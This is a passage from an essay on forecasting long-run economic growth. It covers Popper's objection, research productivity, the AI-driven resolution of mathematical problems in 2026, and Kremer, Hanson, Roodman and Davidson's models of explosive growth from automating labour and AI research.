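In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined one of the conditions behind steady progress by measuring research productivity, the growth rate that a given amount of research produces. They measured the amount of research as an effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

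In the United States, research effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s, while productivity growth fell. Research productivity therefore dropped by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every thirteen years. The same pattern appears in narrower fields such as crop yields and medicine. Transistor density kept to Moore's law, growing about 35% a year, but by the end of the period each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

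These numbers depend on how one counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues counted equal percentage improvements as equal progress, so going from one thousand transistors to two thousand counts as much as going from one million to two million. Someone who thinks the later doubling is a larger achievement will see less of a decline. Under either measure, keeping the percentage rate of improvement steady has needed more and more research.

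This partly helps and partly weakens the reply to Popper. It gives a reason why the rate held steady, and it supports conditional predictions such as "if research effort stops growing, progress will slow". Economists include the same relationship in their growth models as an idea production function, which gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the existing stock of ideas.

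But it also means that steady growth has depended on increasing research effort. If research productivity kept halving every thirteen years, keeping American growth steady until 2100 would take about fifty times today's research effort. It is hard to see where that many human researchers would come from. A forecast of steady growth for the rest of the century must therefore assume either that research productivity will fall more slowly or that something other than people will do much of the research.

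### The break in mathematics in 2026

Until recently, discovery in mathematics seemed to proceed at a steady rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians had proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. The time to resolution closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about a hundred years. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 2% of open conjectures every three years. AI Impacts warned that the data were probably biased, for instance because people remember some conjectures better than others.

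*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) shows a similar pattern up to 2025. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of the hundred most-discussed problems from 1992 to 2025, or less than one a year, and the most in any single year was four. In the six months before December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32, at more than sixty times the earlier average rate. A forecast based on a curve fitted to the earlier data would have been far too low, even with generous error bars.

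On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

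Mathematicians did not expect the October results. Tim Santens, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought one of them, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Two weeks before the release, Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that no mathematician could predict where the field would be in two years, or even in three months.

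People who watched AI instead of the list of open problems had some warning of the break. As djbinder notes, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in mid-2025. The warning came from a change in the conditions behind the old rate, not from the rate itself. Solving these problems no longer depended almost entirely on a limited number of trained people, as it had for decades.

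Popper's argument does affect forecasts of rates when an invention changes how people make discoveries. Forecasting the rate of discovery separately from its content works well as long as each discovery leaves the process of discovery much as it was. For example, a cheaper way to make solar cells doesn't make chemists much faster at finding the next one. But to forecast the rate through a change in that process, a forecaster has to predict when the invention will arrive and what it will be able to do, which requires at least some knowledge of the content.

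The break in mathematics is not evidence of a similar jump in economic growth. Mathematics is unusually suited to AI because computers can check a proof without a laboratory or a clinical trial. That particular pace also can't last, because a list of a hundred problems runs out. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected people who understood the ideas to find some eventually. A steady rate of discovery can change suddenly, as it did in mathematics, but we can't estimate from this example how likely that is in medicine or manufacturing.

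### Which forecasts the argument rules out

Critics usually direct Popper's argument at people who expect rapid change. Masrani quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who sees no evidence that anyone can predict economics or geopolitics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. But a forecast that growth will be 2% a year in 2080 is also an economic forecast more than ten years ahead. It assumes that nobody will discover anything before then that greatly changes the pace of research or production. That is a prediction about future knowledge, and Popper's argument gives no reason to trust it more than a prediction that someone will make such a discovery.

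The evidence on rates doesn't consistently favour either side. Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts tended to overestimate progress, while the record in mathematics led people to expect far too little. Large breaks are rare in most of the series studied, which supports extending the current rate over the next few years, but there is much more time for a break over seventy years.

The argument does rule out some forecasts. Nobody can give a full account of what science will contain in 2100, or describe a radically new concept before anyone has thought of it. Since nobody can claim scientific certainty about a future that depends on such discoveries, the argument also rules out saying that an AI-driven explosion is inevitable by 2060 or that it is impossible.

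Other forecasts are only uncertain. One example is the claim that machines will be able to do most human work by some date, which describes an ability without specifying the invention. Another is a forecast of what would follow if machines had that ability. Davidson's estimate of at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100 also belongs here, because a probability allows for discoveries that nobody foresees.

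A number like that is hard to check. Farmer and Lafond could credibly give a 5% chance that solar modules would get no cheaper because they had compared thousands of similar forecasts with the results. Nobody can do the same for the arrival of transformative AI, which has no earlier cases, so the estimate is only as good as the reasons behind it.

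## The case that ten thousand years of acceleration point to another leap

Forecasters can still extend a trend under Popper's objection if they can explain what keeps it going and have reason to think the cause will last. Economists who study the very long run have an explanation for accelerating growth. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history more output meant more people, who had more ideas. If that loop produced the acceleration, the long record is evidence about how economies work as well as a description of what one economy did.

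### Why the curve reaches infinity

Suppose that the growth rate *g* depends on output *Y*, so that *g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Raising output by 1% raises *g* by about *B*%. Output grows at the rate *g*, so the growth rate itself grows at the rate *B* × *g*.
2. If *g* grows at that rate, its reciprocal, 1/*g*, shrinks at the same rate.
3. A quantity of size 1/*g* that shrinks at the rate *B* × *g* loses (1/*g*) × (*B* × *g*) a year, which is just *B*. So 1/*g* falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line.
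4. The line reaches zero after 1/(*B* × *g*) years, counting from today's growth rate. At that moment the growth rate is infinite, and so is output.

For example, if *B* = 1 and the economy is growing at 2%, 1/*g* is 50 and falls by one a year, so output reaches infinity in fifty years. If *B* = 0.5, it takes a hundred years. If *B* = 0, 1/*g* never changes and growth is exponential.

A rough test is whether 1/*g* fell in a straight line. In Roodman's series for gross world product (GWP), it was about 2,900 around 4500 BCE, about 320 in the eleventh century and about 21 in the 1950s. It fell by 0.46 a year over the first stretch and 0.33 over the second, which is fairly close to a straight line for such rough data. Shorter periods fit much worse. In the seventeenth century, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and China's Ming dynasty fell, 1/*g* rose again to about 770. Since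 the 1950s it has risen slightly, to about 27.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into a small model that predicts a value for *B*. He assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that population grows until income per person returns to a fixed subsistence level. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many discoveries, and everyone can use them because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

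Output in the model is *Y* = *A* × *p*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. The exponent *α* is below one because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last.

- Income per person is *A* × *p*^(*α* − 1). If it stays at subsistence, population must grow 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology.
- Technology grows at the rate *q* × *p*, where *q* is the research productivity of one person.
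- So population grows at the rate *q* × *p* ÷ (1 − *α*).

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its level, which means *B* = 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from 1 million BCE, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, by 0.073% from then until 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. Growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. When Kremer estimated the exponent instead of assuming it, he got 1.03 for the whole series and 1.22 for the series up to 1960, before birth rates fell worldwide. When he weighted all periods equally, the estimates were 1.43 and 0.91, respectively.

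The early figures are guesses, but random errors in them would tend to hide the pattern. If an estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. The exponent, *B*, is less certain. Roodman used a method that treats random shocks more consistently, on data going back to 10,000 BCE, and got about half of Kremer's 1.03 for population. *B* seems clearly above zero, which is enough for acceleration, but it may be well below one.

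Kremer's other test answers part of Popper's complaint that world history has happened only once. Around 10,000 BCE the polar ice melted, and rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in those regions had almost no contact until about 1500. If larger populations have more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have advanced furthest. Kremer collected these figures for about 1500:

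| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance that the four regions that still had people would rank in technology by order of size would be one in 24, or one in 120 counting Flinders Island.

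This is much better evidence than another curve fitted to world population, but it is still one ranking of five places. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking without any effect of population. The model doesn't fit the actual population densities well either. To explain the Old World's density, Kremer needed research productivity to be more than six times his estimate from the world series, and even then the model predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, when the actual figure was 0.36.

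Kremer's fuller model, the best explanation of the long acceleration, also explains why population growth stopped accelerating. As technology improves faster, population growth can't keep up, so income rises above subsistence. Richer parents eventually have fewer children, and population growth slows.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson read the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with sudden changes between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted estimates of world output going back two million years with a combination of exponential curves, each of which dominates until a faster one overtakes it. The average error was under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which also reached infinity in 2004.

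In the version Hanson preferred, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times as fast with farming, and about 140 times as fast again with industry. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

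He thought a new mode might start as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But most fast-growing sectors slow down as the economy around them limits their growth, so finding one is weak evidence that a new mode has begun.

Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted in 1900. One version, a simple sum of four exponentials, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method was better at estimating the speed of a new mode than its timing. This seriously limits its use for dating the next jump. Across both versions, his comparisons with earlier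 modes gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

The estimate of speed has problems too. Doubling every 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year, which the world economy has never come near. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson later used a doubling time of 15 years for industry and predicted that the next mode would double output every week to a month. The estimate also relies on only two jumps between economic modes. The third comparison in his paper was with the growth of animal brains, and brain size may not follow the same rule as economic output.

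### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman wanted an outside view, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for a forecast based on how often similar things have happened before. He contrasted it with the usual inside view, which reasons from the details of the present case, but didn't assume that the outside view should take precedence.

His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He preferred not to start earlier, partly because ideas could not spread as they do now until people had language. His equation gives the change in output over a very short time d*t*:

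d*Y* = (*s* × *Y*^(1 + *B*) + *δ* × *Y*) d*t* + a random shock

The first term is growth from reinvested output, which speeds up as *Y* rises if *B* is above zero. The second is usually a loss, because *δ* is negative when things wear out or people forget them. The shock is a random push up or down at every instant, and its typical size grows with the economy. Later growth builds on the output left after each shock, so a plague in 2000 BCE could delay all later growth. Roodman hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible instead of inevitable.

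He then chose the parameter values that made each observation most probable given the one before, counting the most ancient figures about a third as much as modern ones. He estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With the fitted model, he simulated thousands of alternative histories starting from 10,000 BCE. The real record stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories. Chance made a large difference to the outcome. Output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one run and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others.

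Starting from 2019, Roodman's model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Although the model includes randomness, the chance that output would never reach infinity was about one in 10^69. That figure doesn't measure confidence about the real future because, as Roodman notes, the calculation allows for bad luck and imprecise estimates but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

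Roodman's projected date is fairly robust to errors in the ancient data. Scaling the early figures up or down by as much as historians think plausible kept it between 2043 and 2050. Other choices mattered more. Starting the data at 1 million BCE gave 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used figures for every year after 1950 or only every tenth, and ending the data in 2000 gave 2031. The million-year version also implied a 98% chance that humanity would never have taken off. Roodman explained this by saying that either our ancestors were very lucky or, more likely, the model leaves out something important.

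On this growth curve, output reaches infinity in 1/(*B* × *g*) years, where *g* is the current growth rate. With *B* = 0.55, growth passes 30% a year about seven years before that point, so a curve that ends in 2047 would produce explosive growth around 2040. But that curve implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, and growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%. Starting from the actual rate, the formula puts infinity in the late 2060s, so the recent slowdown delays the projected date by about two decades.

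Although 30% growth is far outside experience, Roodman's forecast is not an outrageous extrapolation when measured in doublings of output. At *B* = 0.55, going from 3.7% to 30% takes only about five more doublings, and GWP has already doubled more than fifteen times since 10,000 BCE, so the forecast extends the record by about a third. However, most of the growth in that record came from rising population. When Roodman applied the model to income per person, it fitted so badly that the median simulated economy had reached infinity by 6600 BCE.

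### Several inputs, and the possibility of collapse

Roodman also asked whether standard growth theory could produce the same behaviour. The usual starting point is the model Robert Solow built in the 1950s, in which people reinvest some output in machines and skills, while labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the model doesn't explain. These fixed rates produce the model's steady growth. Roodman instead let output increase every input, including technology.

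His simplest example leaves out wear and tear and starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output.

1. In the first generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input, so there are two of each. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4.
2. With four times the output to reinvest, each input gains four units and reaches six. Output is 6 × 6 = 36.
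3. Each input then gains 36 and reaches 42, and output is 42 × 42 = 1,764.

Output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. The acceleration comes from technology, because an idea raises the productivity of everything else at once.

In Roodman's model, growth can keep accelerating even if ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and his colleagues found they are, because a larger economy can pay for much more research. The model includes a number that is zero if a given amount of research spending always adds the same amount of technology. Roodman estimated it at about −3 from American data, which means that each doubling of technology cuts the result of the same spending to an eighth. But in his illustrative version of the model, the economy stays unstable unless the number is below −9.

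That result depends on the weakest part of the case, the assumption that labour responds to output as the other inputs do. Roodman makes only a mild adjustment for the fall in birth rates. Davidson thinks that from about 1880 higher output stopped producing more people, which broke the loop. If he is right, the long record supports a new leap only if something else can replace the extra people, and he suggests AI.

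The model can also produce economic decline. Roodman ran it twice with almost identical starting values, 0.03117 and 0.03107 units of every input except labour. In one run the economy stagnated for centuries and then exploded, and in the other it decayed. He also added natural resources, which renew slowly and are used up by production. The explosion came about a thousand years earlier because the growing stock of resources sped up growth. Then production exhausted the resources and output fell to almost nothing. Roodman hoped this was unrealistic, since people would change their behaviour as resources ran short, which the model doesn't allow for.

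The collapse matters because critics often dismiss accelerating models on the grounds that infinite output is impossible, and in this version growth accelerates without output ever becoming infinite. Roodman also points out that real innovations take time to spread, which is enough to prevent infinite output but not enormous growth. The supply of solar energy also limits output.

He himself interprets the infinities as a sign of instability, not as a predicted date. Output might "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between", and he thought economists had paid too much attention to steady growth. This reading is sensible, but it makes the forecast much less striking. If the model mainly implies that the economy is unstable, 2047 has no special importance, and a collapse would fit the model about as well as a boom.

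### What 120 steady years can rule out

Davidson's modest claim that the growth record doesn't rule out explosive growth doesn't depend on any of these models being right. The reasoning, which Davidson calls the "ignorance story", is that someone who doesn't know what caused earlier increases in growth shouldn't rule out another just because growth has been steady for 120 years.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, makes a similar argument about the burden of proof in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He is replying to some critics who say that predicting transformative AI this century requires exceptionally strong evidence because it would break a long pattern of constant growth. Karnofsky points out that constant growth is itself recent. He thinks this reply works whether past growth accelerated smoothly or moved through a series of separate modes, though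 a little less well with modes. Either way, growth in the past two centuries has been far faster than before, so a large rise wouldn't be unprecedented.

I think this argument rebuts the claim that explosive growth is impossible because it has never happened, but it does much less to show that such growth is likely. If we don't know why growth rose, it is hard to know whether it can rise again, and there may be limits that nobody has reached yet. A critic could accept everything Davidson says here and still put the chance of explosive growth at 1%.

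The choice of comparison period also strongly affects the answer. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each successive doubling of world output took after the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and more than 20. Up to 1975, the doubling time shrinks almost without a break. There is no clear trend from 1940 onward, and there is a slight slowdown from 1960 onward. Better statistics can't settle which period to use. In the comments on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one person who had modelled the long record mathematically admitted that the data were too poor for "fancy math" to be clearly better than verbal debate.

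The estimated chance of another leap depends heavily on whether we count in years or in doublings of gross world product. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations in the last ten thousand years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If such leaps arrive at random, at a rate of two per ten thousand years, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1.5%. But gross world product has doubled only about fifteen times since 10,000 BCE, so the same two leaps amount to roughly one for every seven or eight doublings. At 3% growth, the economy will double about three more times by 2100, which makes the chance about one in three.

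One reason to prefer the second is Hanson's suggestion that the number of chances to discover a new growth mode might rise with the size of the economy. If so, a century now offers far more chances than a century under the pharaohs did. But this assumes that a larger economy still means more people working on new ideas, as it did when higher output led to population growth.

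## The case from models in which machines replace labour

Many growth theorists think machines could drive growth as rising populations once did. If machines did nearly all the work that people now do, an economy could add workers by building machines, and most of the models that economists use to explain the past century would predict accelerating growth. This argument doesn't depend on extrapolating past trends, so someone could accept it while distrusting every figure for world output before 1900.

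This is a conditional prediction of the kind that Popper allowed, and it gives no date for when machines will have these abilities.

### Why growth accelerates when output feeds every input

Economists call an input to production accumulable if producing more output leads to more of that input. Capital (machines, buildings and equipment) is the standard example, because people can spend part of what they produce on making more of it. But capital alone can't keep growth going. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. At first the laptops make people more productive, but eventually another laptop adds nothing because nobody is left to use it.

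Adding workers along with the machines solves this problem. If a country built a copy of every factory and staffed the copies with equally skilled people, it would produce twice as much. It wouldn't need twice as many ideas, because ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of factories can use the same one, as the economist Paul Romer stressed in 1990. If the country doubled its stock of ideas too, output would more than double, which economists call increasing returns. When extra output leads to more workers, machines and ideas, increasing returns tend to make growth accelerate, unless new ideas become harder to find very quickly.

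In Davidson's account, this is roughly how the world worked until about 1880. Birth rates in rich countries then started to fall even though incomes were rising, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer increased the population. Labour was no longer accumulable, and the returns to capital and ideas alone weren't strong enough to keep growth accelerating.

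AI could make labour an input that grows with output again. Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. The labour force would then consist of people plus robots, and anyone with money could enlarge it. More ideas would lead to more output, more output to more robots, and more robots to more ideas. Since growth accelerated the last time such a loop existed, he thinks we should by default expect it to accelerate again.

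A digital workforce might also grow much faster than any human population has. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimated that the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiplied three trends: each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms need about a third as much computing to reach the same performance. But more computing only means more workers if the programs running on it can do the work.

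### Why steady growth is hard to explain

The loop has an obvious weakness, which is that ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Growth theorists deal with this through an idea production function:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how much it rises in a year, *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers at the same time. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they make less than twice as much because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers more than they use up the easy finds, and negative if the reverse is true.

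Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(*φ* − 1). If *φ* is exactly 1, as in Romer's 1990 model, the last factor disappears and a constant number of researchers produces constant growth for ever. But if *φ* is 0.9, growth with a constant number of researchers fades towards zero, and if it is 1.1, technology becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists call this a knife-edge, because constant growth requires the help from old ideas to exactly offset the shortage of new ones. Davidson compares expecting this to breaking one tennis player's arm and the opponent's leg and expecting a perfectly even match. Nobody has a good reason to think that the two effects should balance so exactly.

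Other models of steady growth have the same problem with different assumptions. In some, building up capital has to raise productivity by exactly enough to cancel diminishing returns. Robert Solow, who built the standard growth model, wrote that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. In 2007 the economist Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of models needs some knife-edge condition to produce steady growth. Not every such condition is implausible, as Growiec agreed in discussion with Davidson.

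The most popular solution is semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Jones let *φ* be below 1, so each percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last, and steady growth comes from a steadily growing number of researchers. If their number grows at the rate *n*, technology grows at *λ* × *n* ÷ (1 − *φ*). With *λ* at 1 and *φ* at −2, three per cent more researchers every year gives technical progress of 1% a year. The theory also requires growth at a constant rate, but in population, which did grow roughly exponentially for most of the twentieth century.

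Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to this sort of explanation for the past century's growth. The theory implies that growth will slow as the number of researchers grows more slowly, and there are good reasons to expect this. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a lot this century. Jones and John Fernald estimated in 2014 that the rising share of Americans doing research accounted for 58% of growth in income per person since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither the research share nor education levels can rise indefinitely. One projection from a semi-endogenous model has income per person growing by only 0.45% a year on average until 2100.

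Some models are designed to produce steady growth without any such coincidence. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, research would make growth explode if new firms didn't keep appearing and spreading research spending more thinly. Davidson found the model impressive but doubted it, partly because it implies that a government could make output infinite by banning new firms. He still gave about a 25% chance that income per person in the richest countries will keep growing at about 2% until 2100, since economists may be missing whatever keeps growth steady.

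The theory that best explains the steady trend also predicts that the trend will end, even if nobody builds advanced AI. This leaves very little reason to treat 2% as the rate growth naturally returns to.

### Two economies with the same ideas

Two simple cases show how much depends on whether people are still needed. Both set *λ* at 1 and *φ* at −2, close to the −2.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated from American data, so technology can keep growing at 1% a year only if research effort grows at 3%. In both, population is constant, capital does not wear out, and constant shares of output go to research and new capital. Technology initially grows at 1% a year and capital at 3%.

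In the first economy, people still do most of the work. With labour constant, output is *Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3), where *K* is capital.

1. A 1% rise in capital adds only a third of 1% to output. So 3% more capital adds 1%, technology adds another 1%, and output grows at 2%.
2. Research spending is a constant share of output, so research effort also grows at 2%. This is less than the 3% needed, and the growth rate of technology begins to fall.
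3. Capital is now growing faster than the output that pays for it, so its growth rate falls too.

Output keeps rising for ever, but its growth rate halves in a hundred years and halves again over the next two hundred.

In the second economy, machines do all the work, so output is *Y* = *A* × *K*. Suppose output at the moment of the switch is the same as in the first economy.

1. A 1% rise in capital now adds a full 1% to output. Output growth jumps to 4%, with 3% from capital and 1% from technology.
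2. Research effort grows at 4%, which is more than the 3% needed, so technology speeds up.
3. Output is growing faster than capital, so there is more to invest for each existing machine, and capital speeds up as well.

| Years after the switch | Growth if people are still needed | Growth if machines do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 8% |
| 75 | 1.1% | 16% |
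| 90 | 1.1% | 40% |

Growth in the second economy passes 30% after about 85 years, and output becomes infinite after a hundred. Ideas are just as hard to find as in the first economy, and each gain in technology still takes more research than the last, but the machines allow research to grow by more than enough to offset this.

Growth accelerates if capital's exponent, *α*, is large enough. A 1% gain in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for more capital, which raises output again, and so on. If *α* is a third, the total gain in output is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on, which comes to 1.5%, half of the 3% needed to keep growth steady. If *α* is two-thirds, the total is exactly 3%, and above two-thirds growth accelerates. Davidson gives the general condition as *α* > −*φ* ÷ (1 − *φ*). Roodman estimated *φ* at −3 for this kind of equation, which raises the threshold to three-quarters. With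 either threshold, growth can accelerate even if machines fall somewhat short of doing everything, or if land, which nobody can manufacture, matters a little.

This result holds in many models. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models in which AI automates essentially all work and found that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, has dramatic effects in a wide range of them. Davidson found the same when he altered standard models of recent growth, including ones in which technology improves at a constant rate whatever anyone does. In the constant-rate models, the growth rate rises without limit but never becomes infinite.

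The date is much less robust. If the second economy tripled the share of output that it invested in machines, its growth rate would pass 30% after about 28 years instead of 85. A mechanism like this can explain why growth would accelerate, but how soon growth reaches a given rate depends on how much people invest and how productive the machines are.

Investment also limits how fast a fully automated economy can grow. The stock of machines can't grow faster than the share of output invested in them, multiplied by what each dollar of machines produces in a year, minus wear and tear. The world's capital is worth very roughly three years of output, so each dollar of it comes with about 33 cents of output a year. If people invest a quarter of output and lose 5% of their machines a year, the stock grows at only about 3%. Growth of 30% would take machines that produce about four times as much for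 their cost. Full automation therefore doesn't bring explosive growth straight away unless the machines are also very cheap. Hanson's 2001 model of computers replacing labour assumed that computers were getting cheaper quickly, with their productivity doubling every two years, and its growth rate rose from 4.3% to 45%.

### Automating some of the work

Real automation happens one task at a time. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which output comes from a large number of tasks, all of them essential. As Davidson explains it, the effect on growth depends on how the pace of automation changes:

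- If machines take over a batch of tasks and then automation stops, growth rises for a while and falls back.
- If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth settles at a higher steady rate.
- If they take over a rising fraction, such as half of the remaining tasks in one year, two-thirds in the next and three-quarters in the year after, growth can keep accelerating, as long as technology is also improving.

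If machines can never do some essential tasks, those tasks eventually hold growth down. Many economists consider this objection decisive, but growth could be very fast for some time before that happens.

Other models state the condition as an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below one, there is a ceiling on what a given number of workers can produce, however many machines they have. That ceiling disappears above one, because enough machines can make up for any missing worker, even if the machines are imperfect replacements.

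Growth also depends on which work the machines can do. If they do all the research but production still needs people, growth accelerates only if *φ* is above zero, and at −2 it fades. As in the first worked case, this is because better technology doesn't produce enough extra output to support the extra research. Davidson replies that working out how to automate a factory is itself research, so a world with fully automated research might automate production soon afterwards. This is plausible, but it is a claim about technology that the model doesn't contain.

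If machines do all the production but research still needs people, the models are more favourable, because capital no longer has diminishing returns. If machines also do the research in Davidson's version, a 1% gain in technology raises research effort by about 9%, three times what is needed to pass, even with land and other natural resources accounting for a tenth of production and research.

In a middle case, machines gradually account for more of the value of what people produce. If capital's share of income were the same in research as in production, it would have to exceed 75% for growth to accelerate with *φ* at −2. Davidson puts the actual share at about 40%, up about 5% in twenty years. He thought it could reach 75% by the end of the century, but that would also require automation to speed up, because at the recent pace it would take well over a hundred years.

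### Automating AI research

The newest work models a smaller loop, in which AI improves AI. AI companies already use AI to help develop AI, and if AI systems did all of that research, the results might arrive much sooner than robots in every factory. *φ* also appears to be higher for computing than for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues' data gives about 0.8 for computer hardware, and a 2020 study by Tamay Besiroglu gives about 0.85 for machine learning software. Each doubling under Moore's law made the next only about 13% harder, and the number of researchers needed grew so much mainly because there were so many doublings.

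Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains a model of this loop. *A* now stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work the AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power.

1. The amount of AI labour is *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power that the AI researchers run on. Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips.
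2. Putting this labour into the idea production function in place of *R* gives d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* + *φ*).
3. If *C* stays constant, efficiency grows ever faster when *λ* + *φ* is above 1, and its growth fades when the sum is below 1.

At the economy-wide value of −2, the feedback loop dies out. At 0.85, it produces explosive growth as long as *λ* is above 0.15, a condition that is easily met. The outcome therefore depends on whether good ideas run out as quickly in software research as in other research. The software estimate covers a much shorter period than the economy-wide one, and spending on computing was rising quickly for almost all of that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers.

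Besides the software loop, AI could create feedback loops by designing better chips or by running the factories that make more of them. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, about 65% for chip technology, and about 80% for chip production. This order makes sense because building more chips with existing technology is mostly a matter of investment, like the second worked case, while better software depends entirely on new ideas. But the chip loops are slower and need a lot of physical work, so a person who doubts that machines can do physical work should give more weight to the software figure.

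Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine loops like these in one semi-endogenous model. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. With numbers based on recent trends in AI, output in the model becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

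Six years is very soon, but the six years begin only once AI can do all software research. The model allows for bottlenecks, which don't change the result as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI is enough to speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power from outside. In an intelligence explosion, AI capabilities become infinite at a finite date. AI has long been part of feedback loops without either happening. A company's report that AI has sped up its research is therefore evidence that the loop exists, but very little evidence of how strong it is.

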